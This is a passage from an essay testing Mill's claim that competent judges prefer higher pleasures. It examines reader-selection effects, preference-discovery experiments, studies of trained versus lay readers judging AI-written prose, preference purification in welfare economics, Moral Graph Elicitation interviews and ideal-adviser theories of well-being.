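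Literary prizes are not a safe source of right answers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recounts a 1975 experiment in which the publisher Houghton Mifflin received a prize-winning novel by Jerzy Kosinski, retyped under a pseudonym. The publisher rejected it, but wrote that several readers had admired the writing. The experiment shows that two sets of professionals can reach different decisions about the same book. It doesn't prove that the readers failed to recognise quality, because a publisher can reject a book for commercial reasons even if it admires the writing.

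*Consistency* may mean that a judge gives the same answer each time, but a judge who always chooses push-pin over poetry is as consistent in this sense as one who always chooses poetry. It may also mean that judges agree with one another. One established method in the psychology of creativity defines a work as creative to the extent that experts independently agree that it is, which makes it impossible for the experts to share a mistake.

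Experts don't always agree either. A 2004 study found very high agreement about the creativity of teenagers' poems, stories and essays, but *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists kappas of only 0.27 to 0.39 for experts applying pass-or-fail tests to the structure, coherence and pacing of stories. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

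Researchers can raise agreement by choosing which comparisons to keep. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of texts that professional evaluators had scored after eight hours of practice with a common set of criteria. The dataset keeps a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores were far enough apart. This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but someone who looked only at the remaining pairs would overestimate how much experts agree. Some of that agreement would also come from the eight hours of practice.

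### Who keeps reading

Even a fair test can't correct for how people come to know poetry, because those who like it are more likely to persist with it. Suppose 100 people try poetry. Twenty persist, and 18 of them prefer it to push-pin, as do 10 of the 80 who stop. Support for poetry is then 90% among those who persisted but only 28% among everyone who tried it.

A defender of poetry will say that the 80 gave up too early and that most would have come to prefer it, while a critic will say that the 20 persisted because they were the sort of people who like poetry. The numbers are consistent with both explanations, because if all 100 had persisted, anywhere from none to all of the 80 might have preferred poetry. Overall support could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 98%.

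A researcher could narrow this down with an experiment that recruits beginners, pays a randomly chosen half to keep reading for a year, and compares the two halves. If 50% of the paid readers and 28% of the others preferred poetry, the extra reading would have raised that share by 22 percentage points. The researcher should run the same experiment with push-pin, because its most experienced players also chose to keep playing. It would still be debatable whether the paid readers had learned to appreciate poetry or had just got used to it.

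### When experienced judges disagree

Two of the 20 people who persisted prefer push-pin. Mill claims that the capacity for higher feelings dies without use, so these two may have lost the ability to enjoy poetry. If the researcher accepts this explanation and removes them, support for poetry among the competent judges rises from 90% to 100%. But if the researcher treats preferring push-pin as itself the sign of a lost capacity, she will disqualify every dissenter, and support will be 100% whatever people prefer.

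Researchers can test Mill's claim instead of using it this way, by checking whether people lose the capacity for higher pleasures before or after they turn to lower ones. They could follow a group of readers for several years, regularly testing whether each reader can still understand a difficult poem and be moved by it. If these abilities fade before a reader turns to push-pin, that supports Mill's explanation. If a reader still enjoys poetry a great deal but prefers push-pin, her vote should count.

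The rule has to apply in both directions. A literature professor who hasn't played a silly game since childhood may no longer be able to enjoy one, and if so, her preference for poetry shouldn't count either.

Schaupp argues that Mill treats the preference for higher pleasures as an empirical matter but relies on inconclusive evidence. She concludes that, without better evidence, his claim that these pleasures are of higher quality is unsupported. One of her criticisms, which Saunders accepts, is that people may refuse to give up reading because they want a varied life.

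Saunders replies that a proper test is a choice between some poetry and some push-pin, not between having both and having only one. He admits that Mill did not specify the comparison carefully and may have been wrong to shift from comparing pleasures to comparing modes of existence.

Saunders also shows how the results of Mill's test could contradict Mill's own opinions. Some writers have speculated that Mill's marriage was never consummated. Saunders sees little evidence for this, but points out that if Mill was sexually inexperienced, his opinion of sexual pleasure would count for little under his test. Competent judges might rank some sexual pleasures above many others, and Mill would have to accept their ranking under his own theory.

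Saunders's main defence is still that Mill could take the preference for poetry for granted. A researcher who is using data to discover the preference can't do that, and Schaupp's criticism holds for that purpose.

### Why some tastes go untested

Many people never try poetry. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (*Preference Discovery*, 2018) explain how this can happen even to a perfectly rational person. They imagine an agent called Alice, whose tastes never change but who has to discover them by experience. She learns how much she likes something as soon as she has consumed a meaningful amount of it. But trying something new means giving up something she already knows she likes, so she never tries some things.

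According to the theory, people are less likely to discover a taste if they are impatient, poor, short-lived or averse to risk. The same is true if the thing is rare or expensive, looks unpromising, or must be consumed in large amounts before they know whether they like it. Poetry is cheap and easy to find, but many people expect to dislike it, and a fair trial may take a long time.

People's remaining mistakes will tend to be pessimistic. If Alice expects too much of something, she tries it and finds out, but if she expects too little, she stays away and never learns that she was wrong.

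Delaney and colleagues tested the theory online with 646 people, who spent a budget on invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value that determined the participant's earnings. Participants saw only a rough guess at this value until they bought a unit of the fruit, and then learned it exactly. They could always buy "bread", whose value they knew.

Only 16% of people with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50% of those with 20. In the last of the 20 rounds, 97% tried nothing new. At that point, about a third of participants had tried every fruit they thought was better than bread but had missed at least one that was better. Participants' beliefs about the fruits were accurate on average at the start, but were too low by an average of 2.9 points after 10 rounds and 2.0 after 20. The true values ranged from 50 to 80.

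The losses from these mistakes were modest. In the last round, people achieved 91% of the highest possible value in the 10-round version and 95% in the 20-round version. But people's choices settled down before they had discovered all their tastes, which matters more to someone studying preference data. A person who chooses push-pin every evening for years may never have found out whether she likes poetry.

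This is a reason to distrust the 80 raters in the opening example who know only push-pin. Their answers are guesses, and if they passed up chances to try poetry, their guesses of poetry's value are probably too low on average. They still might not rank poetry above push-pin if they tried it.

The theory is less useful for deciding whether to count people who tried poetry and stopped. If one evening is enough to discover a taste for poetry, they know their own preferences and the researcher should count them, but if it takes a year, they are more like people who never tried a fruit. Delaney and colleagues take the necessary amount of experience as given, and in their experiment one purchase is always enough. They also give each fruit a fixed value, so their results can't show whether a taste for poetry grows with practice.

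### What trained readers prefer

Recent studies have compared which AI-generated writing trained and untrained readers prefer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people from leading US creative-writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three AI models, all since superseded, did the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without being told which was which. No writer judged their own work. The study collected 10,920 judgements, including those from a separate task on how well the passages matched an author's style.

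At first the models had only instructions and sample passages to work from. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a model, which means training it further, on the author's complete works. The results for writing quality were:

| Readers | Chose AI (instructions and samples) | Chose AI (fine-tuned) | Agreement, as kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | about 27% | 58% | 0.41, then 0.67 |
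| General | about 57% | 70% | 0.08, then 0.12 |

(The percentages in the first column of results follow from the study's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82.)

If the researchers had pooled everyone's answers for the passages written from instructions and samples, the result would have depended on the mix of readers, as in the poetry example. Each pair went to three trained readers and 19 general readers, so a simple pool would have favoured the AI passages even though the trained readers clearly disliked them.

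*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports what appear to be the same trained readers' judgements, along with those of 131 lay readers. It counts the majority verdict on each pair, which makes the trained readers' preference look stronger. The majority of trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning, while a single trained reader preferred it about 73% of the time.

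The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more, quoted specific lines more often, and discussed imagery, narrative voice and how a passage revealed a character's inner life. One lay reader criticized an imitation of David Foster Wallace for its unbearably long sentences, even though Wallace was known for writing long sentences.

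The trained readers look more competent by the tests of discrimination and consistency. They notice more, and their verdicts depend more on the passage and less on the reader. Their preference also responded to changes in the writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that had counted against the AI passages, and the trained readers then narrowly preferred the AI passages. The general readers' low agreement is harder to interpret, because they may have chosen carelessly or had different tastes.

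The trained readers' agreement could also come from their training. Some of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that writing programs push students towards a particular style, and that many students arrive having read the same books. They had also chosen to spend years studying literature, just as the 20 people had chosen to persist with poetry. So the study can't show whether training improved their judgement, gave them a shared taste, or attracted people who already had that taste.

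A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed 21 of the writers cases in which they had preferred an AI passage to a human one. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and missed the more original piece. Several decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and the human experience behind it than in the finished text. They may be right, but they changed their criteria after learning which passages their old criteria had favoured. A researcher who lets judges revise their criteria in this way will have trouble finding evidence against the ranking they want to defend.

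These studies also don't compare different kinds of satisfaction. The readers judged which of two passages of literary prose was better written, not which they would rather read. An excellent judge of prose may be no better than other people at judging whether reading it is a higher pleasure than playing a game.

A comparison of poetry with push-pin would face a further problem, because people's opinions of a poem are linked to their beliefs about who wrote it. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated AI and human poems about equally overall but gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI. The belief may have made them like the poems less, or they may have assumed that poems they disliked were by AI. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers who rated a poem more highly were more likely to think a person had written it, even when an AI had. The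 link was no weaker among readers who write poetry.

Researchers can hide a poem's author from a judge, but she will still know whether she is reading poetry or playing push-pin, so poetry's reputation may influence her answer however experienced she is.

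## Reconstructing reflective preferences from choices and interviews

Even a competent judge may give a researcher two different answers. She may plan on Monday to read poetry on Saturday evening, then play push-pin instead. Whether this was weakness of character or a change of mind matters for Mill's test. Economists have tried to settle such cases by correcting people's choices for error. More recently, some AI researchers have interviewed people about what matters to them.

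### Films for tonight and films for later

People's taste in films seems to depend on when they will watch them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999), people chose lowbrow films more often to watch immediately than to watch later. A blog post, *four weddings and discount rate* (2009), describes a talk about a similar experiment, in which about 60% of participants chose the lowbrow film for that night and the proportions roughly reversed when the film was for a week later. These figures come from one listener's memory, so they are only a rough guide.

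Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at home for as long as they liked. They picked films in advance by adding them to an online queue, but chose which one to watch on the night itself. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

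145 American volunteers gave samples of the films two ratings from 1 to 7, one as "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, and one as "want" films, which offer mainly short-term enjoyment. Milkman and colleagues subtracted the "want" rating from the "should" rating to get a "should" score, and used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, had the highest score, and the science-fiction thriller *Alien vs. Predator* had one of the lowest.

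The results imply that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in succession, they were also more likely to return the second one first if the first had the higher "should" score (13.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% if it had the lower score). The true difference may be larger, because some customers had probably watched the first film before the second arrived.

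Still, these effects are small, especially as the 17% comes from films near opposite ends of the scale. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, only 55% tended to keep "should" films longer. A "should" film is also not quite the same as a higher pleasure, because the volunteers rated films for their long-term benefits, which Mill's judges are supposed to set aside. Someone may put off an instructive documentary because it is dull.

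### Which choice to believe

Milkman and colleagues attribute the delays to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. If they are right, there is good reason to treat the advance choice as the truer one. The customer made it before she was tempted, with her longer-term interests in mind, and Mill would say that she later gave in to the nearer good.

They also found that customers who had rented more films showed less of a delay. They reason that experience should not have reduced the delay if keeping highbrow films longer were a sensible strategy. But a shorter delay is consistent with two kinds of change. A customer may make herself watch documentaries sooner, acting on the preference she had when she ordered them. Or she may stop ordering documentaries that she never feels like watching, so that her orders match what she prefers on the night.

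There is also a case for trusting the choice on the night. Ordering a serious film for next week takes no effort today, and it lets the customer think of herself as someone who watches serious films. By Saturday she has relevant information she didn't have on Monday: how tired she is and who is coming round.

Advance choices also depend on when people make them. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Similarly, a judge who plans her Saturday straight after a moving poetry reading avoids the influence of her mood on Saturday, but her mood while planning may still affect her choices.

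### Removing the errors

Behavioural welfare economics is the attempt to measure people's well-being while accepting that their choices are often inconsistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the field's usual method and calls it *preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

The economist assumes that each choice results from an underlying preference plus some error. She lists the kinds of error. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, include lapses of attention, missing information, limited reasoning ability and lack of self-control. The economist then removes the effects of these errors and takes whatever remains to be what the person really prefers.

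There are two main ways to remove errors from people's choices. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that people made when something impaired their judgement, and keep only the rankings that stay the same across the remaining situations. Others estimate the size of each error and subtract it. Han Bleichrodt and his colleagues imagine a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses, sets both distortions to zero, and uses the corrected model to choose.

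Suppose a judge picks poetry over push-pin 60% of the time when choosing for next Saturday, but only 40% when choosing for tonight. In a Bradley-Terry model, poetry's score is about 0.4 higher than push-pin's in advance and about 0.4 lower on the night. An economist who blames weak self-control would say that poetry's true lead is 0.4 and that temptation lowers it by 0.8 on the night. Another economist, who thinks people flatter themselves when they plan ahead, would say that push-pin's true lead is 0.4 and that vanity adds 0.8 to poetry's score in advance. The two models predict exactly the same choices, so no amount of this data can show which is right, and the ranking comes from the economist's decision about which choices were mistakes.

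Sometimes that decision is easy. Energy suppliers in some markets sell an identical product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. Everyone can agree that these customers would rather pay less, and Infante and colleagues point out that the order of the prices provides an objective ranking to check the choices against. They contrast this with an experiment in which students put a median value of $3.12 on a coffee mug when choosing between it and money, and $7.12 when the experimenters had first given them the mug and then offered to buy it back. Such a large difference would be hard to justify, but nothing about the mug shows whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. In this respect, choosing between poetry and push-pin is much more like valuing the mug than choosing a tariff.

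### Whether a preference remains

Infante and colleagues' deeper objection is that there may be no preference left once purification has removed the errors. In their example, Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers.

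SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could calculate which is better if some formula combined health and enjoyment into a single value, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. Suppose it doesn't, and he concludes that neither option is better all things considered. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. He makes no error of reasoning if he takes it, so his choices can depend on the display, as Joe's do.

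If we insisted that a perfectly rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up to satisfy that rule, and the made-up preference would tell us very little about Joe.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an *inner rational agent*, a flawless reasoner with consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological basis for such an agent. Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slower, reflective one. There is no particular reason to expect the reflective system to have a full set of preferences of its own, as the inner agent is supposed to, because it evolved later and may mainly help the automatic system when that system runs into difficulty.

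The argument shows that removing errors from people's choices can't guarantee a ranking. A judge who finds poetry and push-pin on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense, might be like SuperReasoner, with no basis for choosing except which is closer to hand. But the argument doesn't rule out a settled preference underneath inconsistent choices. A judge might reach for push-pin whenever the box is on the table and still be clear that she would rather have read.

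Reflection can also produce a preference that wasn't there before. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between imaginary gambles broke the axioms of his theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, decided that the axioms were right, and changed one of his choices, though his first answers still appealed to him. He may have discovered what he already preferred, or he may have formed a new preference because he wanted to be consistent. The same two explanations may apply to a judge who thinks hard about poetry and push-pin.

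### Informed preferences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that reconstruction can survive these objections if it aims at the right target. The theories he discusses hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer, and they differ over which preferences count:

- *Actual preferences* are the ones that people happen to have when they choose, including those that result from misinformation or confusion.
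- *Informed preferences* are the ones that people are able to form from accurate information and careful judgement.
- *Ideal preferences* are the ones that people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning.

Fumagalli defends the version based on informed preferences. Actual preferences are often inconsistent or mistaken. Ideal preferences belong to someone so different from the real person that it is unclear why they should matter to her (a difficulty that also affects theories about fully informed advisers). Informed preferences need only meet standards of accuracy and consistency to a reasonable degree, and those standards can vary with the choice.

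Fumagalli answers the inner-agent objection by arguing that these standards apply to the preferences themselves, not to the psychological process that produced them. A researcher can check whether a judge knows the options and whether her choices form a cycle without assuming that she has a perfect reasoner inside her. He gives the example of Bernheim's more recent work, in which one option is better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If her choices vary, it is indeterminate which option is better for her, unless some of those choices result from a demonstrable mistake about what the options are.

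This is a good reply, but it leaves the Saturday problem unsolved. The judge picks poetry in advance and push-pin on the night, and she knows well what each is like. She hasn't made the kind of mistake Bernheim's test corrects, so the test gives no ranking.

Fumagalli also considers the objection that economists cannot feasibly reconstruct informed preferences because too many reconstructions fit the same choices. He answers that inconsistency is rarely widespread enough to prevent this. Most people's choices contain a consistent core, and experiments suggest that people are often willing to revise a circular set of choices once they notice the circularity. Researchers can also use evidence other than choices. They can ask factual questions to test whether someone has understood the options, track her eye movements to see whether she looked at them all, and find out which choices she would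 make again.

Where inconsistencies remain, Fumagalli thinks researchers can often settle for a range. If the most someone will pay for a thing varies between situations, researchers can at least set upper and lower limits on that amount. Suppose that on Monday the judge would need five hours of push-pin to make up for losing an hour of poetry, and on Saturday she would need two. Her exchange rate is then between two and five, and poetry ranks higher hour for hour whichever day's answer the researcher uses. But if half an hour of push-pin would be enough on Saturday, the range runs from a half to five, and the researcher can't tell from the data which she ranks higher.

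Reconstruction is therefore feasible for some pairs of satisfactions and not for others, and it is most likely to fail for the pairs that people disagree about. Fumagalli accepts that researchers usually have to make assumptions about what welfare is to reconstruct preferences, but he attributes this to the nature of welfare, not to a fault in his theory. That may be fair if the aim is to improve people's lives, but these assumptions are more of a problem for someone trying to learn Mill's ranking. A researcher who assumes that using one's mind is part of living well will be inclined to treat Saturday's game as a lapse, and will then conclude that the judge really prefers poetry.

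### Interviewing people about what matters

If people's choices don't reveal which ones they stand by, a researcher can ask them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a method for asking large numbers of people. They developed it to decide how a chatbot should respond to questions on which people disagree.

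Each participant picks a question, such as how a parent should deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. A chatbot then asks what a good response should take into account. Many people begin with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks about times when they made a similar choice, or about someone they admire, and what they or that person paid attention to. The chatbot tries to leave out anything that is only a means to an end. In the paper's example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs one that is open, but what she cares about is whether they can talk intimately there.

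The chatbot summarises the answers on a *values card*, which has a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. One card from the trial, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide someone towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes. The system also merges cards that seem to express the same value.

A language model then writes short stories about fictional people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second and notes the situation in which it applies. The values and arrows form the *moral graph*.

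Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to find the leading values. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that score highly themselves. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's score, even if nobody has compared D with B.

They tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. The questions were about abortion, parenting and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought that their own value's final position was fair, even though most values had not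 ranked highest.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the values of people with relevant experience often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled those people as experts. This would be useful for Mill's test, because it would let experience count without anyone choosing the judges. Their evidence concerns a single value. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As more votes came in, this value climbed to the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

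The voters were judging fictional people and did not need to have made the same change themselves. Many had not. A value's rise in the graph shows that readers found it convincing in a story. Mill's judges, by contrast, were supposed to have enjoyed both pleasures they compared.

### Strong evaluation and what "wiser" compares

The method draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor's concept of *strong evaluation*. In weak evaluation, wanting something is enough to make it good, as when a person chooses whichever of two desserts she fancies more. In strong evaluation, people judge their wants by standards that don't depend on how strong those wants are, and describe the options as noble or base, deep or shallow, worthy of them or beneath them. For example, someone at a reading might want to mock a bad poem but think it would be petty.

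This is close to what Mill needed. His "sense of dignity" looks like a case of strong evaluation, since a person who refuses to become a contented pig is doing more than reporting a weaker desire for the pig's life. Following Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a standard people use in choosing that is more than a means to an end. An interview that brings out such standards therefore records whether a judge thinks poetry is better or just feels like it more often, which ratings and pairwise choices leave out.

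But voters are asked which of two values is wiser, not which is nobler or more worthwhile. In the paper, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given situation if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. This might be because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters.

On the parenting question, participants agreed that someone who moved from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" had become wiser. In the story, both values were about giving a child a sense of achievement, and curiosity was the better way to do it. But participants found no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two a *shift in focus*. It doesn't count as becoming wiser, because the person has decided that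 something else matters without understanding the first thing better.

Moving from push-pin to poetry would usually be a shift in focus too. A reader might care about lines that put a feeling into words, and a player might care about making her friends laugh. Neither makes the other unnecessary, so the graph would probably have no arrow between them. It might well have arrows *within* each activity, since voters could agree that someone who used to play push-pin to win and now plays for the company has become wiser. That agreement would be evidence about which reasons for playing push-pin are better, but not about whether push-pin ranks below poetry.

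Voters might also find a value that covers both activities, such as noticing whether one needs quiet or company on a given evening. People might rightly think this wiser than always choosing poetry, but it would help them decide when to choose each activity without ranking the two.

"Wiser than" votes rank reasons for acting. They could support a ranking of satisfactions only if researchers changed the question, perhaps by asking whether someone who gave up one way of enjoying life for another had gained or lost something important. Even then, the rankings would apply only to particular situations and would not show how much of one satisfaction makes up for the loss of another.

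### Whether the interviewer shapes the answer

An interview can change the preferences it is meant to record. Klingefjord and colleagues include a transcript of a chatbot interviewing a Christian woman who began by saying that abortion was murder. After several questions about her faith and her past, the chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed at first, but only if the user was a Christian, because helping people follow other religions would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was about her personal values and asked again, and she said no. It then asked whether the card would be right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

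The card in the transcript doesn't mention Christianity, so it leaves out the condition she insisted on three times. This is only one conversation, but it shows that participants can end up with a card they don't fully endorse. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 89.1%. People may feel well represented because an interviewer listened patiently and described their views flatteringly.

The stories give the language model even more influence. It determines what two values have in common, and its instructions are to make the move from one to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results vulnerable to the model's biases and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway voters. They suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed.

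Researchers could test whether the votes depend on how a story is told by writing each story in both directions. Half the voters would read about a woman who gives up push-pin for poetry and comes to understand herself better, and the other half about a woman who gives up poetry for push-pin and learns to stop showing off. If majorities in both groups say that she became wiser, they are responding to the storytelling. To test the interviews, researchers could randomly assign the same people to interviewers with different instructions and check whether the interviews produce the same values. They could also repeat the interviews a few months later.

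If a judge's preference is evidence of a fact about poetry, an interviewer's leading question makes that evidence less reliable. But if the judges' preferences determine the ranking, a preference first formed during an interview might count as much as any other, provided the judge still holds it afterward.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the ideas behind values cards into a general criticism of preference data. They argue that a list of preferences doesn't distinguish between values, passing fads, social pressure and addiction. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. Preferences also record what people choose but not why, so a disagreement about values looks like a difference in taste.

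They think that purified preferences make the problem easier to see without solving it. To remove the errors, someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting influence, and the preferences themselves don't settle that. Even the choice of questions depends on a view about values. A researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity has to ask about situations that test it, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, which requires already having some idea of what integrity is.

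Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would be built to separate lasting values from tastes and cravings, record how values support one another, and distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from those that result from pressure or manipulation. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. They give values cards as one example of the approach, which they describe as still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

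A thick model could help test Mill's claim that people who turn to lower pleasures have usually lost the capacity for higher ones. If a woman used to read and now plays push-pin, her choices alone don't show why she changed. A record of her reasons might show that she has come to value her friends more, or that she is too exhausted to concentrate and misses reading.

The danger is that the interviewing model determines the ranking in advance. A push-pin player who says she values the friendship gets a values card, but if she says the game is just fun, the model may class her enjoyment as a taste and leave it out. A reader who talks about beauty and understanding still gets a card. Bentham thought the fun was what made push-pin worth playing, so on his view the model would have excluded the strongest reason in its favour before anyone voted.

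## Ideal advisers who know every life from the inside

A judge who plans to read but plays push-pin instead knows both activities, but many people know only one. For example, a carpenter named Martha might play push-pin with her friends most evenings and never have wished to read. Neither her choices nor an interview about her reasons can show how she would rank poetry if she knew what it was like. Yet some philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of her, who knew all the relevant facts, would want.

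Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says Mill's competent judges helped inspire the idea of an ideal adviser. Mill's judges are real people who have read poetry and played push-pin, whereas an ideal adviser is an imaginary version of Martha who judges what is good for Martha. To derive Mill's ranking from such verdicts, a researcher would have to show that almost everyone's adviser agrees.

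### What the adviser wants, and for whom

The simplest theory is that something is good for Martha if she wants it, but people can want things by mistake. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass without knowing it contains poison. To rule out such mistakes, the philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), looked to the desires a person would have after confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. On this version, what the informed Martha would want is good for the actual Martha.

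What a person's fully informed self wants for itself is a poor guide to what is good for her when the two need different things. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no desire to check. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self wants a hard mathematical problem, which would be of little use to the labourer.

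Peter Railton avoids this in his 1986 version by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want, given that person's situation. Connie Rosati, one of the main critics of such theories, calls this informed self an Ideal Advisor.

Suppose the adviser vividly knows what an hour of poetry and an hour of push-pin are like, and would choose poetry for herself. On Brandt's version, poetry is better for Martha. Railton's adviser also considers that Martha would spend the hour puzzled and bored, so she may want Martha to want push-pin tonight, and perhaps a good teacher next year. This advice sounds better, but it is a worse guide to Mill's ranking because it mixes up how good poetry is with how ready Martha is for it. To avoid this, the researcher would have to ask about an hour of poetry that Martha could appreciate.

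An ideal adviser would know what a lifetime of push-pin is like, so her refusal of one would count for much more than a refusal from a survey respondent who can't picture it.

It is less clear what the adviser should base her advice on. Shemmer points out that John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path for John's own benefit, and an adviser's wishes for Martha might likewise not serve Martha's interests. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. A ranking of satisfactions has the same problem, because if the researcher tells the adviser to want the higher satisfaction for Martha, the adviser must already know which one is higher.

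Shemmer proposes a weaker requirement that the adviser could, at least in principle, justify her advice to someone Martha has good reason to trust. In his example, an adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. It would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert just because her adviser wanted her to. A taste for poetry may be similar, since someone can know everything about a poem and still not care for it.

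### How the facts are presented

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman argued that a person can form different desires from the same facts, depending on how she represents them. Loeb also thinks that presentation matters. Martha's adviser might learn about reading by watching a film of a woman sitting silently in a chair, or by hearing an actor read the poem aloud. She might learn about push-pin from a page of rules, or from a recording of friends laughing over a game. All of these are accurate, but if she prefers poetry after hearing the actor and reading the rules, and push-pin after watching the film and hearing the friends laugh, there is no single answer to what she would want if fully informed. Showing her everything may not help, because the order could also affect her preference.

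Sobel's 2009 paper suggests a partial reply, though he was answering a different objection. The philosopher David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires *make* things good should try to improve those desires. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the real time. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Sobel answers that we improve someone's information to give her a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. In a careful ice-cream tasting, people cleanse their palates and the organisers vary the order of the flavours. This helps each person find her favourite without assuming that there is a correct one.

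If Sobel is right, someone who thinks the judges' preferences constitute Mill's ranking can still require the judges to be well informed. His answer also gives a reason to favour some presentations over others. The adviser needs to know what reading is like for the reader, and the silent film shows only what it looks like to an onlooker. The most accurate presentation would presumably be the experience itself, which leads to a difficulty Sobel raised fifteen years earlier.

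### Living as a scholar and as a carpenter

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable because a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Martha could either remain a carpenter who never wishes to read, or take evening classes and become a scholar of poetry. Sobel considers two ways her adviser could get to know both lives.

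In the *serial* procedure, the adviser lives one life after the other and remembers everything. If she is the scholar first, she starts the carpenter's life remembering the poetry she has read. She can then learn what it is like to give up reading, but she is supposed to judge the life of someone who never wanted to read. If she is the carpenter first, she comes to poetry with decades of memories that the scholar lacks. In either order, she misjudges the second life because she remembers the first. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination, where an adviser who lived through 1963 in several lives would feel the full shock only the first time.

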